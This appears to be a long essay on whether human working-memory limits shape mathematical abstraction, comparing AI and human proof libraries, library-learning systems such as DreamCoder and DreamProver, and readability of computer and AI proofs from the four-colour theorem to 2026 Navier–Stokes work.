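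An inline claim is a fact that an author proves inside a longer proof, where no other theorem can use it. A private entry has a name, but other files can't use it. The last column shows how many times the written length must double to reach the unpacked length.

All four AI libraries fall between CSLib and PhysLib on that last measure, so a huge unpacked length is not a sign that the author had a small memory. But the AI libraries build on Mathlib and therefore inherit many layers of human definitions.

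The other columns show a clearer difference. The AI systems stated 12 to 21 new facts per hundred steps, compared with six to eight in the human-written libraries. So they cut their proofs into more pieces, even though one might expect a machine with plenty of memory to write long, unbroken arguments. They also left those pieces where nobody else could use them. In Atlas, 61% of the text is in entries that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib.

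This could still have little to do with memory. The Mathlib community also keeps a collection of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. Contributors presumably have the same working memory whichever collection they write for, but their expectations about whether anyone will build on the result differ. This supports Aenugu's view that reuse makes a concept worth having. Subject matters too, since the average number of inline claims varies seventeenfold between areas of Mathlib. The library's age also matters, because people have been reorganising Mathlib for years.

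People made only 3.3% of entries private even in the one-off proofs, so reuse does not explain why so few entries are private. An author with a small memory also has no obvious reason to make lemmas public, so the low share probably reflects the community's customs.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary prose, citing only what came earlier in the book. The proofs in Thomas Heath's English translation contain 1,889 citations. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 3,575 over three attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made more than 4,900. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

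The researchers suggest that people cite established theorems to save mental effort, while the models treat everything they are allowed to cite as equal. That is plausible, but 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same route as Heath's and differed in how much they spelled out. The models were told to list everything they used, whereas Heath often left basic assumptions unstated. A fresh copy of the model also wrote each proof, without having proved the earlier propositions. A student who had worked through them in order would know which ones were useful, and this familiarity could account for some of the difference regardless of the student's memory capacity.

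### How to recognise a memory limit

Several other pressures would produce the same compression. Short expressions save paper, regular systems are easier to teach, and citing a lemma means a computer doesn't have to prove it again. Boguraev and colleagues add that people write mathematics for other people, so authors have reason to consider their readers' needs as well as their own.

Working memory limits how much a person has to keep in mind at once, which can be very different from the total length. Take this sum:

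1 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 + 7 × 8

Someone working in their head could do all the multiplications first, but they would then have to remember 2, 12, 30 and 56 until they added them. If they instead added each product to a running total, going from 2 to 14, 44 and 100, they would never have to remember more than two results. Both methods take four multiplications and three additions, so the running total doesn't save paper or computing time, but it is easier for someone with a small memory.

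In a proof, the equivalent is the number of earlier facts that later steps still need. Researchers could count these facts at every line of a formal proof. Written length, unpacked length and the number of citations don't measure this. If memory limits shaped human proofs, the count should rarely exceed a handful, whatever the proof's length or subject. Authors should also tend to prove a lemma shortly before they use it. Researchers would have to give less weight to facts that readers already know well, since experts can combine them into large chunks.

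Machine proofs should then have higher counts than human proofs with the same purpose and subject. But language models may have learned from human texts to keep the count low. A cleaner comparison would use programs that never learned from human proofs, such as the theorem prover that found Wolfram's 307-step proof.

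## Experiments on whether machines form their own abstractions

Language models learned mathematics from human texts, so their proofs can't show what a reasoner with a much larger memory would have come up with alone. Some researchers have tried to find out by hiding a concept from a model. Others have built programs that start with very few concepts and score better when their solutions are shorter.

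### How much a language model can keep track of

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the most text it can use at one time, including the question and its own working so far. The model chooses each new token using a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token in the window a weight, and it draws most on the tokens with the largest weights.

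Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation for a model released in June 2026, gives a context window of a million tokens, enough for several hundred thousand English words. People can hold about four chunks in working memory, but the two numbers measure different things. A context window is more like an open book, which makes every page available to a reader who can still think about only a few things from it at once. Unlike the reader, the model can consult every page at each step. Models can also take notes, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 gets better results on long tasks by using its own.

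A model may fail to use text that is in its window. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Scores averaged over the whole range were 24.3% lower than scores for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for one version of GLM-4.7. Some of the drop reflects missing text rather than poor attention, because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window. But in *General Decision Models* (2026), where the middle was left in, all three models tested were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the text.

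Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, came closer to testing working memory. They adapted a psychology experiment in which old information makes newer information harder to recall. For example, a model might read that a patient's blood pressure is 120, then 128, then 125, and have to give the latest reading. In the main test, models tracked 46 categories of words, each updated between 3 and 400 times. Accuracy fell by a similar amount each time the number of updates doubled, and most wrong answers were out-of-date values. Larger models did better, but models with longer context windows did not. Telling a model to ignore the old values hardly helped.

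Wang and Sun contrast this with earlier experiments in which people's performance levelled off as the interference grew. Those experiments used different material, and newer models may do much better. Still, the claim that machines lack the human limit needs qualifying. Machines can use far more text than a person can, but they can also lose track of which of many similar facts is current, and a longer context window doesn't prevent this.

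### Starting from human notation

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in existing texts. The mathematical texts use mathematicians' notation, so a model that wrote dx in some private way would predict them badly. Later training often rewards correct answers or proofs that Lean accepts. This doesn't encourage new notation either, since Lean accepts only its own language and a proof is shorter if it can cite Mathlib.

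*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models depend on familiar definitions. It took 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts from scratch, and paired each with a mathematically equivalent version that uses Mathlib's definitions. Specialised theorem provers scored about 26 percentage points lower on Tao's versions than on the Mathlib versions. General models also did worse on Tao's versions. GPT-5.1, for example, solved 52% of them, compared with 65% of the Mathlib versions.

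This looks like the chess masters' trouble with randomly placed pieces. But Mathlib also contains many proved facts about its definitions, whereas Tao's version came with little more than was needed to state each exercise. The models therefore had to prove more, as well as work with less familiar material.

### Hiding zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a language model could work out zero for itself. They trained models on 10,000 sums with two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of the sums used zero as a number, but the digit 0 appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. They then tested the models on 1,000 sums that used zero, such as 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

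The main model had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the same size as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Before training it on any sums, the researchers trained it on English web pages, after turning most numerals into words and removing pages with mathematical signs. They trained another model of the same size only on the sums.

When the training sums contained no zeros, neither model learned to do sums with zero, although both did well on new sums without it. When just 64 of the 10,000 training sums contained zero, the model trained on English got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. The other model needed about twice as many examples with zero to do equally well.

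Zeng and colleagues also hid each of the other digits in turn. The model did best with digits in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. In base 8, it did worst with 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that the model could fill in a number between others it had seen but not one outside their range.

The training sums contained a clue to zero, because their answers included 1 and −1 but nothing in between. To use this clue, the model would also have had to guess that the missing number was written as 0, a sign it had seen only at the end of longer numbers. So the test combines finding a concept with guessing a convention. People were also slow to take this step, and used a sign for an empty place for centuries before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628.

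Two models with a billion parameters also failed, but they too are tiny by current standards, and none of the models wrote out any working before answering. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is also hard to repeat with them, because their training data includes text about zero. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem with the billion-parameter models by replacing every digit and sign with a new token, but a more capable model might still recognise ordinary arithmetic.

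Few tests of current models examine whether they form their own abstractions. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, rank new concepts as the highest level of mathematical creativity, but point out that specific objects, such as counterexamples, are easier to check and so a better place to start. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system in which language models suggest lemmas that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib lacks. These lemmas are useful, but they fill gaps in existing mathematics rather than introducing new concepts.

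According to the August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, AI had found counterexamples and applied known techniques in unexpected places, but had not built a substantial new conceptual framework. The essay does not cover later AI proofs, which may or may not contain new concepts.

### Finding the shared part

Library learning is a more direct way to study how a machine could form concepts. A program solves many small problems, looks for parts that its solutions share, and stores those parts as new commands. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example.

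Suppose the program has to double every number in one list and subtract one from every number in another. If it has no command for going through a list, it has to write out the whole procedure both times:

double(list) = if the list is empty, give an empty list; otherwise give (first number × 2), followed by double(the rest)

subtract(list) = if the list is empty, give an empty list; otherwise give (first number − 1), followed by subtract(the rest)

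The two procedures differ only in what they do to each number. Putting f in place of that operation gives a general command, which programmers call map:

map(f, list) = if the list is empty, give an empty list; otherwise give f(first number), followed by map(f, the rest)

Doubling is now just map with "× 2" as f, and subtracting is map with "− 1".

Whether defining map is worthwhile depends on how many problems use it. Suppose each long procedure takes 20 symbols, the definition of map also takes 20, and each solution that uses map takes 3. For one problem, defining map lengthens the total from 20 symbols to 23. For two problems, it shortens the total from 40 to 26, and for ten, from 200 to 50. DreamCoder's score adds the length of the library to the length of all the solutions, so it accounts for the number of problems, which Aenugu's conditions leave out.

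DreamCoder repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the problems, trying the likeliest ones first.
2. It rewrites its solutions in equivalent ways, looks for shared parts that would shorten the total, and adds them to the library.
3. It trains a neural network to predict which commands a new problem will need, using problems it has solved and others it has made up.

The second step is harder than in my example, because solutions seldom match so neatly. Even the solutions for doubling and subtracting could be rewritten in about 100 trillion ways. DreamCoder can search them only because it stores them in a compact form that takes minutes to compute.

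Each new command can build on earlier ones. In one run, DreamCoder learned to pick out the numbers in a list that meet a condition, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest. In under ten minutes, it found a five-command program that sorts a list by taking the largest number, the second largest, and so on. Written with only the starting commands, the program has 32 steps, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by trying every possibility would take more than 10⁷² years.

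A bigger library gives the program more commands to choose from at each step, but having fewer steps matters more. Ten commands can form 10³² sequences of 32 steps, while 30 commands can form only about 24 million sequences of five. The neural network also helps by predicting which commands are worth trying, much as a mathematician needs to know which groups of facts are worth unpacking.

Ellis and colleagues also tried versions that stored entire solutions without looking for shared parts. DreamCoder solved more new problems than these versions in every area, so compression helped beyond remembering past work. The program needed new commands because long solutions take too much searching, not because its working memory was small. Even a computer a million times faster would need 10⁶⁶ years to find the sorting program without a library.

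### Learning lemmas

Library learning has a mixed record in formal mathematics. LEGO-Prover, an early system, saved lemmas as it worked to reuse later. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that the system collected more than 20,000 lemmas but used only about 6% of them in the final stage of solving problems. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions. The system did about as well when the researchers stopped it from sharing lemmas between problems. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), suggests that the lemmas were too specific to be useful elsewhere.

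Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had more success in *DreamProver* with a method modelled on DreamCoder. Their system starts with an empty library and tries to prove about 100 training theorems in Lean, breaking any that are too hard into smaller ones. It then groups similar results, and a language model proposes general lemmas for each group. The system keeps only the lemmas it can prove, discards near-duplicates, and drops the least used lemmas when the library is full. The libraries stayed below 100 lemmas.

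The system then tried new theorems about inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. On average it proved 61% more of them than Hilbert, an earlier system, and its proofs were about half as long. It reused 58% of its lemmas, and they appeared in 71% of the successful proofs. It also wrote 48% fewer tokens than Hilbert, not counting those it used to build the library.

The researchers tested simpler versions on 154 inequalities:

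| Version | Inequalities proved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| No repeated refinement of the library | 76 |
| No refinement and no grouping | 53 |
| No library at all | 55 |

So a library of badly chosen lemmas was no better than none, much as bad groups made searching harder in the planning experiments. The full system's library was also smaller, but the experiment doesn't show how much size mattered, because refinement also changed which lemmas were in the library.

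### Giving machines human limits

The brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas language models sometimes use a great deal of computation on simple questions. Aenugu suggests giving machines signals like boredom and frustration to stop them from searching wastefully and prompt them to look for new concepts. The signal could be a drop in how much progress a model makes for the computation it uses, so the model would not have to feel anything. But Aenugu also thinks that discovering new concepts may require a different model design.

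Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *AI for Mathematics*, had already asked whether mathematical AI should copy human limits. They saw a case for both answers. A machine meant to complement people may be most useful if it can do what they can't, such as finding patterns in huge amounts of data. But limited resources may help people choose which problems to work on.

The simplest way to impose a limit is to shorten a model's memory. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine models, mostly small or old, on tasks such as tracking several account balances. Some models received the full history of the task, and others received only the recent part and a summary of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one.

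This counts against the idea that a small memory helps in itself. It is weaker evidence against Aenugu, because the tasks gave the models little chance to invent anything. The models also had no practice like S.F.'s with digits.

Another way to test this is to make a model condense what it has learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without notes. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of general lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

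When writing lessons, the model sometimes grouped puzzles that had little in common, left out the conditions under which a rule applied, or drew too narrow a rule from a run of similar examples. In a related experiment, models could choose whether to keep the original examples or condense them. They mostly kept the examples, and were about twice as accurate as models that had to condense. More capable models also eventually became less accurate. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, rose to 80% as it built them up, and had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 ended higher than it started, but its score rose from 40% to 58% before falling to 48%.

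Pressure for brevity therefore helped DreamCoder but harmed GPT-5.4. I suspect the main reason is that nothing checked whether GPT-5.4's lessons were still true after it rewrote them, whereas DreamCoder's rewritten programs have to do exactly what the old ones did. DreamProver similarly has to prove each lemma before storing it. The tasks were also very different, so this is only a guess, but it fits the fact that a summary, unlike a definition, may lose something that matters.

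None of these experiments tests the signals that Aenugu proposes. DreamProver has something a little like frustration, because after a fixed number of attempts it stops trying to prove a theorem directly. But it then breaks the theorem into parts, and it looks for new lemmas at the next stage whether or not it got stuck. A proper test would give two copies of a system the same problems and the same amount of computation, and have only one look for new concepts when progress slowed.

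### Whether people can understand the results

Many of DreamCoder's commands are easy to understand once someone has given them sensible names. The short sorting program is much clearer than the 32-step version, although it sorts slowly because it looks for each number separately. In another experiment, DreamCoder started with a few basic commands from a 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. After five days on 64 processors, it had rediscovered map and several other standard tools of modern programming.

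DreamCoder had not read any human programs, so this is some evidence for Ruelle's suggestion that logic, as well as the human brain, leads people to certain concepts. But people chose the starting commands and the problems, which resembled exercises from an introductory programming course. A program that looks for short solutions to human problems may well find human concepts. For example, when the researchers gave DreamCoder formulas from physics revision sheets, it came up with vector addition and a general form of the inverse-square law.

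DreamProver's lemmas are also readable, but mostly because they are well-known theorems, which its language model had probably seen before. Zhang, Sun and colleagues take shorter proofs as a sign of better ones, arguing that people generally find them easier to read, but they did not test this on readers. The artificial number system that writes 18 as 25 − 7 and the unfamiliar lemmas in Wolfram's proof both show that brevity does not guarantee clarity.

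## Computer and AI proofs that people struggled to read, 1976 to October 2026

Mathematicians had trouble reading one another's proofs long before computers wrote any. These older cases help show how much of the difficulty with machine proofs comes from the machines.

### Long proofs by people

In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the proof, which also had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof in 1824. He was paying for the printing, so he condensed the argument so much that it was hard to follow. He published a longer version two years later.

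Other proofs shrank because someone found a better concept. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker needed 98 pages to show that certain systems of polynomials break up into basic pieces, much as whole numbers break up into primes. In 1921 Emmy Noether derived a more general result from a single assumption, that no chain of such systems can keep growing for ever. Modern proofs take less than a page. By contrast, Grigori Perelman's 2002 and 2003 preprints proving the Poincaré conjecture were short but sketchy, and other mathematicians wrote several hundred pages to fill in the details.

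The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is still very long. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that mathematicians announced it was complete in 1983, although one large case remained open. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that case in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. About a hundred authors contributed to the original proof, no referee ever read all of it, and mathematicians are still writing a simpler version. In October 2026 the company Axiom posted a formalisation of the classification in Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) cites this formalisation as an example of machines turning human mathematics into code.

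New concepts can also make a proof harder to read. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, in four papers that used a theory he had invented. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in 2018, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. A journal published the papers in 2021, but as Fukui notes, mathematicians have generally not accepted the proof.

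### The four-colour theorem and surveyable proofs

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any flat map, if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. This map must contain at least one of a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries.
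3. For each arrangement, a computer showed that four colours are enough for any map containing it, as long as they are enough for every smaller map.
4. Four colours are enough for every smaller map, because the map in question is the smallest exception. So they are enough for this map too, and there is no exception.

The proof took 139 pages, not counting the computer's work. A reader can grasp the outline in a few minutes, but nobody could check all the arrangements by hand.

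In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can read through it and take it in as a whole. Nobody had surveyed the step done by computer, and mathematicians believed it because they trusted the computer and its program. That trust rests on experience, like a physicist's trust in an instrument, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was partly an experimental result.

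Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian genius called Simon. Simon begins by giving ordinary proofs, but later just says he has checked results whose proofs are too long to write out. The other Martians can confirm only some of these results, but they come to accept them all and add them to their mathematics with the note "Simon says".

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. Other critics pointed out that people who do a long calculation on paper also rely on experience, because they trust themselves not to slip. The classification of finite simple groups is another difficulty for Tymoczko, because mathematicians wrote all of it in the traditional way, but it is doubtful that anyone has grasped the whole proof.

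In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. His proof removed most of the doubt about the original program, but did not make the argument any easier for a person to follow in full.

### The Robbins problem

A proof can be opaque without being long. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to produce all the laws of Boolean algebra. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms don't matter. With + for "or" and n for "not", the remaining one is:

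n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Several well-known logicians failed to settle the question. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover, EQP, settled it after about eight days of searching. The proof built on an earlier result by Steve Winker, who had shown that it was enough to find two elements c and d for which n(c + d) = n(c).

The proof has fewer than twenty lines, but they contain long strings of nested n's and brackets, with no hint of why one line should lead towards the answer. Bernd Dahn published a revised version for mathematicians in 1998. Louis Kauffman later rewrote the proof in a notation that leaves out the plus signs and draws a box round an expression to mean "not". With square brackets for the boxes, the equation becomes:

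[[xy][x[y]]] = x

The left-hand side had 19 signs in the original notation and has eight in Kauffman's, counting each box as one. Kauffman's notation also makes it easier to see which parts belong together, as the helpful spacing did in the experiments on algebra. A new notation therefore helped people understand a proof found by a program that did not imitate human mathematicians. Wolfram's 307-step proof comes from the same kind of search but has no landmark like Winker's, which may be why similar attempts to understand it have not succeeded.

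### Proofs with too many cases

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui, the referees worked on it for years and then declared themselves only "99% certain" because they could not check all the computations.

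Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the entire proof, which he and his collaborators finished in August 2014. To prepare for it, he reorganised the written argument and published it as a book. The project therefore made the human part of the proof more orderly and confirmed the rest, but readers still depend on a computer for the many cases.

The 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek has hardly any human part. It shows that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A single colouring proves the first half, and a patient person could check it. For the second half, a computer had to rule out more than 10²³⁰⁰ colourings, mostly in large batches, and the record of its work filled 200 terabytes.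 Someone reading a thousand characters a minute without a break would need about 380,000 years to finish it, and would still not know what, if anything, is special about 7,825.

An idea can sometimes replace most of the cases in a computer proof. In 2014 a computer proved that for any sequence of 1,161 terms, each +1 or −1, there is a number d such that adding up every dth term from the start gives a running total that reaches 3 or −3. The proof took up 13 gigabytes, later reduced to 850 megabytes. The next year Terence Tao proved in about thirty pages that in any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, these totals go beyond every limit, not just 3. He used recent work in number theory and an online collaboration, but not the computer's proof. That proof is still useful because Tao's doesn't show that 1,161 terms are enough to reach 3 or −3.

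### AI proofs that people could read

The AI proofs of 2026 came mostly from language models, and some were fairly easy for specialists to read. In April, GPT-5.4 solved Erdős problem 1196, a question left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved a weaker result as a doctoral student, could identify the surprising idea, which came in the first step. Dahlgren reports in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* that Lichtman compared it to move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

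In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. To check a counterexample, a reader has to calculate one determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place, which may take some algebra but not a long argument. This check leaves a lot unexplained. Yang-Hui He spent a month discussing the two-dimensional case with chatbots, and neither people nor machines had settled it.

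The best-documented case is the unit distance problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. He used a square grid, scaled so that a common distance between its points became the unit. For example, before scaling, a point well inside a grid with spacing 1 has 12 others at distance 5, such as those 5 steps along a row or 3 steps along and 4 up, and 16 at distance √65. In larger grids, the most common distance occurs more often per point, but the total number of pairs at that distance still grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better.

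In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It replaced the grid with lattices in more and more dimensions, which come from number systems that extend the whole numbers. Each lattice point has several coordinates, each a point on a plane, so keeping only one coordinate turns the lattice into a flat pattern. The model found lattices with a great many steps that have length 1 in every coordinate, and each of these steps produces pairs of points one unit apart in the flat pattern.

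If f measures the number of dimensions, the pattern has at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ/2 pairs, where A is larger than B and neither depends on f. For n points, the number of pairs is then roughly n to the power log A / log B, and this exponent stays above 1 however large f becomes.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof in under five pages, although it relies on published theorems. The model wrote the original proof in one go, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. The mathematicians simplified it further. The model had used many prime numbers, but Will Sawin noticed that one was enough. It had also used a slightly more awkward family of number systems, and it remains unclear why.

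Their worked example gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that exponent, the extra factor reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, at which the factor reaches 2 when n has only 22 digits. Computational Complexity (2026) quotes Sawin's remark that the paper with this sharper result is about as long as OpenAI's write-up. By early June others were publishing optimised versions, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

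OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the disproof because he knew the relevant number theory, whereas Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal for work in other areas, did not feel able to assess it in detail. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without hints could try every string of k bits. The disproof may be fairly simple by this measure. Its main hints are to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small.

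In the same collection, Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof taught mathematicians anything about the problem. The proof shows that number theory can contribute much more to such questions than they had suspected, but it provides no new geometric tools. Other systems also seem to have been able to find the central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro that, without internet access, produced a 22-page draft with the same approach.

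Human limits may explain why people had missed the idea. Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer than mathematicians can without being overwhelmed. Despite these limits, people understood the idea once the model had found it.

### From vortex to readable account

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The proof shows that when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof within 88 hours of the first agents starting. GPT-6 Astra formalised it in Lean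 in another 17 hours.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page write-up, at 800 hours a page. This rough guess compares hours of human labour with the elapsed time of machines working in parallel, but it gives some idea of how much easier it has become to make a proof checkable.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University, set out to make the proof readable as well. They posted the first part of their account in September. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) is over 100 pages long, and they claim no original mathematics in it. The main idea, though, is simple enough to explain briefly.

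The proof begins with a vortex that shrinks and speeds up, but this flow does not quite satisfy the equations. The mismatch amounts to a force that becomes infinite, which the problem's rules do not allow. The proof therefore adds small, rapid ripples called pulses. A pulse's velocity averages to zero, but its effect on momentum depends on the square of the velocity, whose average is positive. Similarly, cos x averages to 0, but cos² x averages to 1/2. If the pulses have the right size and direction, their average effect cancels the mismatch. This leaves smaller errors, which further rounds of correction reduce until the remaining force is smooth.

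Multiplying a pulse's strength by *a* multiplies its effect by *a*², which is never negative. Two families of pulses can therefore cancel a mismatch only if it lies between two particular directions, and the vortex's shape has to ensure that it does.

On 27 November, Lei and Ren posted a new version, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). They kept two of OpenAI's ideas: combining two families of pulses, and balancing five totals so that a change in one part of the vortex does not disturb the rest. They replaced an infinite series of corrections to the vortex with a finite construction, and repeated corrections to the pulses with a single equation whose solution gives the required correction directly. The simplified proof still runs to more than 117 pages, less than a third shorter than the original, and most of the gain came from reorganising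 the proof.

Specialists could do this partly because they recognised many of the ingredients. Lei and Ren compare the pulses with oscillations that earlier mathematicians had used to produce a chosen average effect in a fluid. Parts of the proof were also already useful elsewhere. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, a paper from September 2026, applies the proof's variables to a different flow. Nobody seems to have tested whether mathematicians outside the field can follow either of the Fudan accounts.

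Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used several language models to prove a related result, that a fluid without viscosity can also break down under a smooth force. They had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August, but Buckmaster called the first version "the most horrendous I have ever read". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they wanted more time to improve the write-up but published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI, which suggests that competition can leave readers with a worse text. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop".

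People also accepted some results because Lean had checked them, before many had read the proofs. In August an internal Claude model proved in about 120 pages that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that mathematicians can use complex numbers as coordinates on it. Yang-Hui He believes mathematicians now accept the result mainly because Claude later formalised the proof.

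### Thirteen million lines for a known proof

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages. In September 2026 Anthropic released a formal version that Claude had written in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is about 100,000 lines per page of Wiles's proof, although Wiles could cite earlier work that Claude had to prove.

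Nobody is likely to read all 13 million lines of Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but people can understand the theorem without reading them, because Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that specialists already knew. The length of a formal proof is therefore no guide to whether people understand the result. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation.

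The project also showed that machines have trouble keeping track of long proofs. Anthropic reports that the dozens of Claude agents working on it soon lost sight of the state of the project and stopped collaborating well. They succeeded after switching to a platform that kept a map of how the theorems depended on one another, with a description of each in ordinary language. Like the outlines and named lemmas that help human readers, this map helped to make up for the agents' failing memory and let them find and reuse earlier results.

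### Hundreds of papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Yang-Hui He, mathematicians generally agree that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to wrong claims. OpenAI had not formalised all the results or checked every paper.

The number of papers is itself a difficulty. A person who could digest one a week would need nearly 14 years to get through the whole release. Nobody has the expertise to read all of it, and the specialists who can judge a given paper also have their own research to do. Reading also matters more than it did for the Navier–Stokes proof. Readers can take their time understanding a proof that has passed Lean, but when there is no formal version, someone has to read the proof to find out whether it is correct.

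De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that many mathematicians were unhappy with the AI results of 2026, partly because companies announced them before the usual review. Two months after the October release, it was still too early to say how many of the papers contained ideas that others would use.

### Length, authorship and time

The table compares the main cases. The lengths are in very different units. A "readable version" is one that mathematicians wrote or reorganised for other people.

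| Proof | Original length | Readable version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth-degree equations, 1799 | 500 pages | Abel's new proof | 25 years |
| Simple groups, announced 1983 | 10,000–20,000 pages | In progress | Over 40 years |
| Four colours, 1976 | 139 pages and computation | Outline only | None complete |
| Robbins problem, 1996 | Under 20 lines | Dahn's revision | 2 years |
| Kepler conjecture, 1998 | 250 pages and 3 gigabytes | Written part only | 14 years |
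| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | 200 terabytes | None | None |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | Short paper | Under five pages | Ready at announcement |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | 166 pages | Over 117 pages | Under 3 months |

Length is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to digest. The Robbins proof is very short but took two years to digest, whereas specialists reworked the Navier–Stokes proof in under three months. The content seems to matter more. The four-colour, Kepler and Pythagorean proofs are long because they have many separate cases, and later work has mostly made these easier to check. The Navier–Stokes proof is long because it develops a few ideas in detail, so readers could identify the ideas and look for simpler ways to carry them out.

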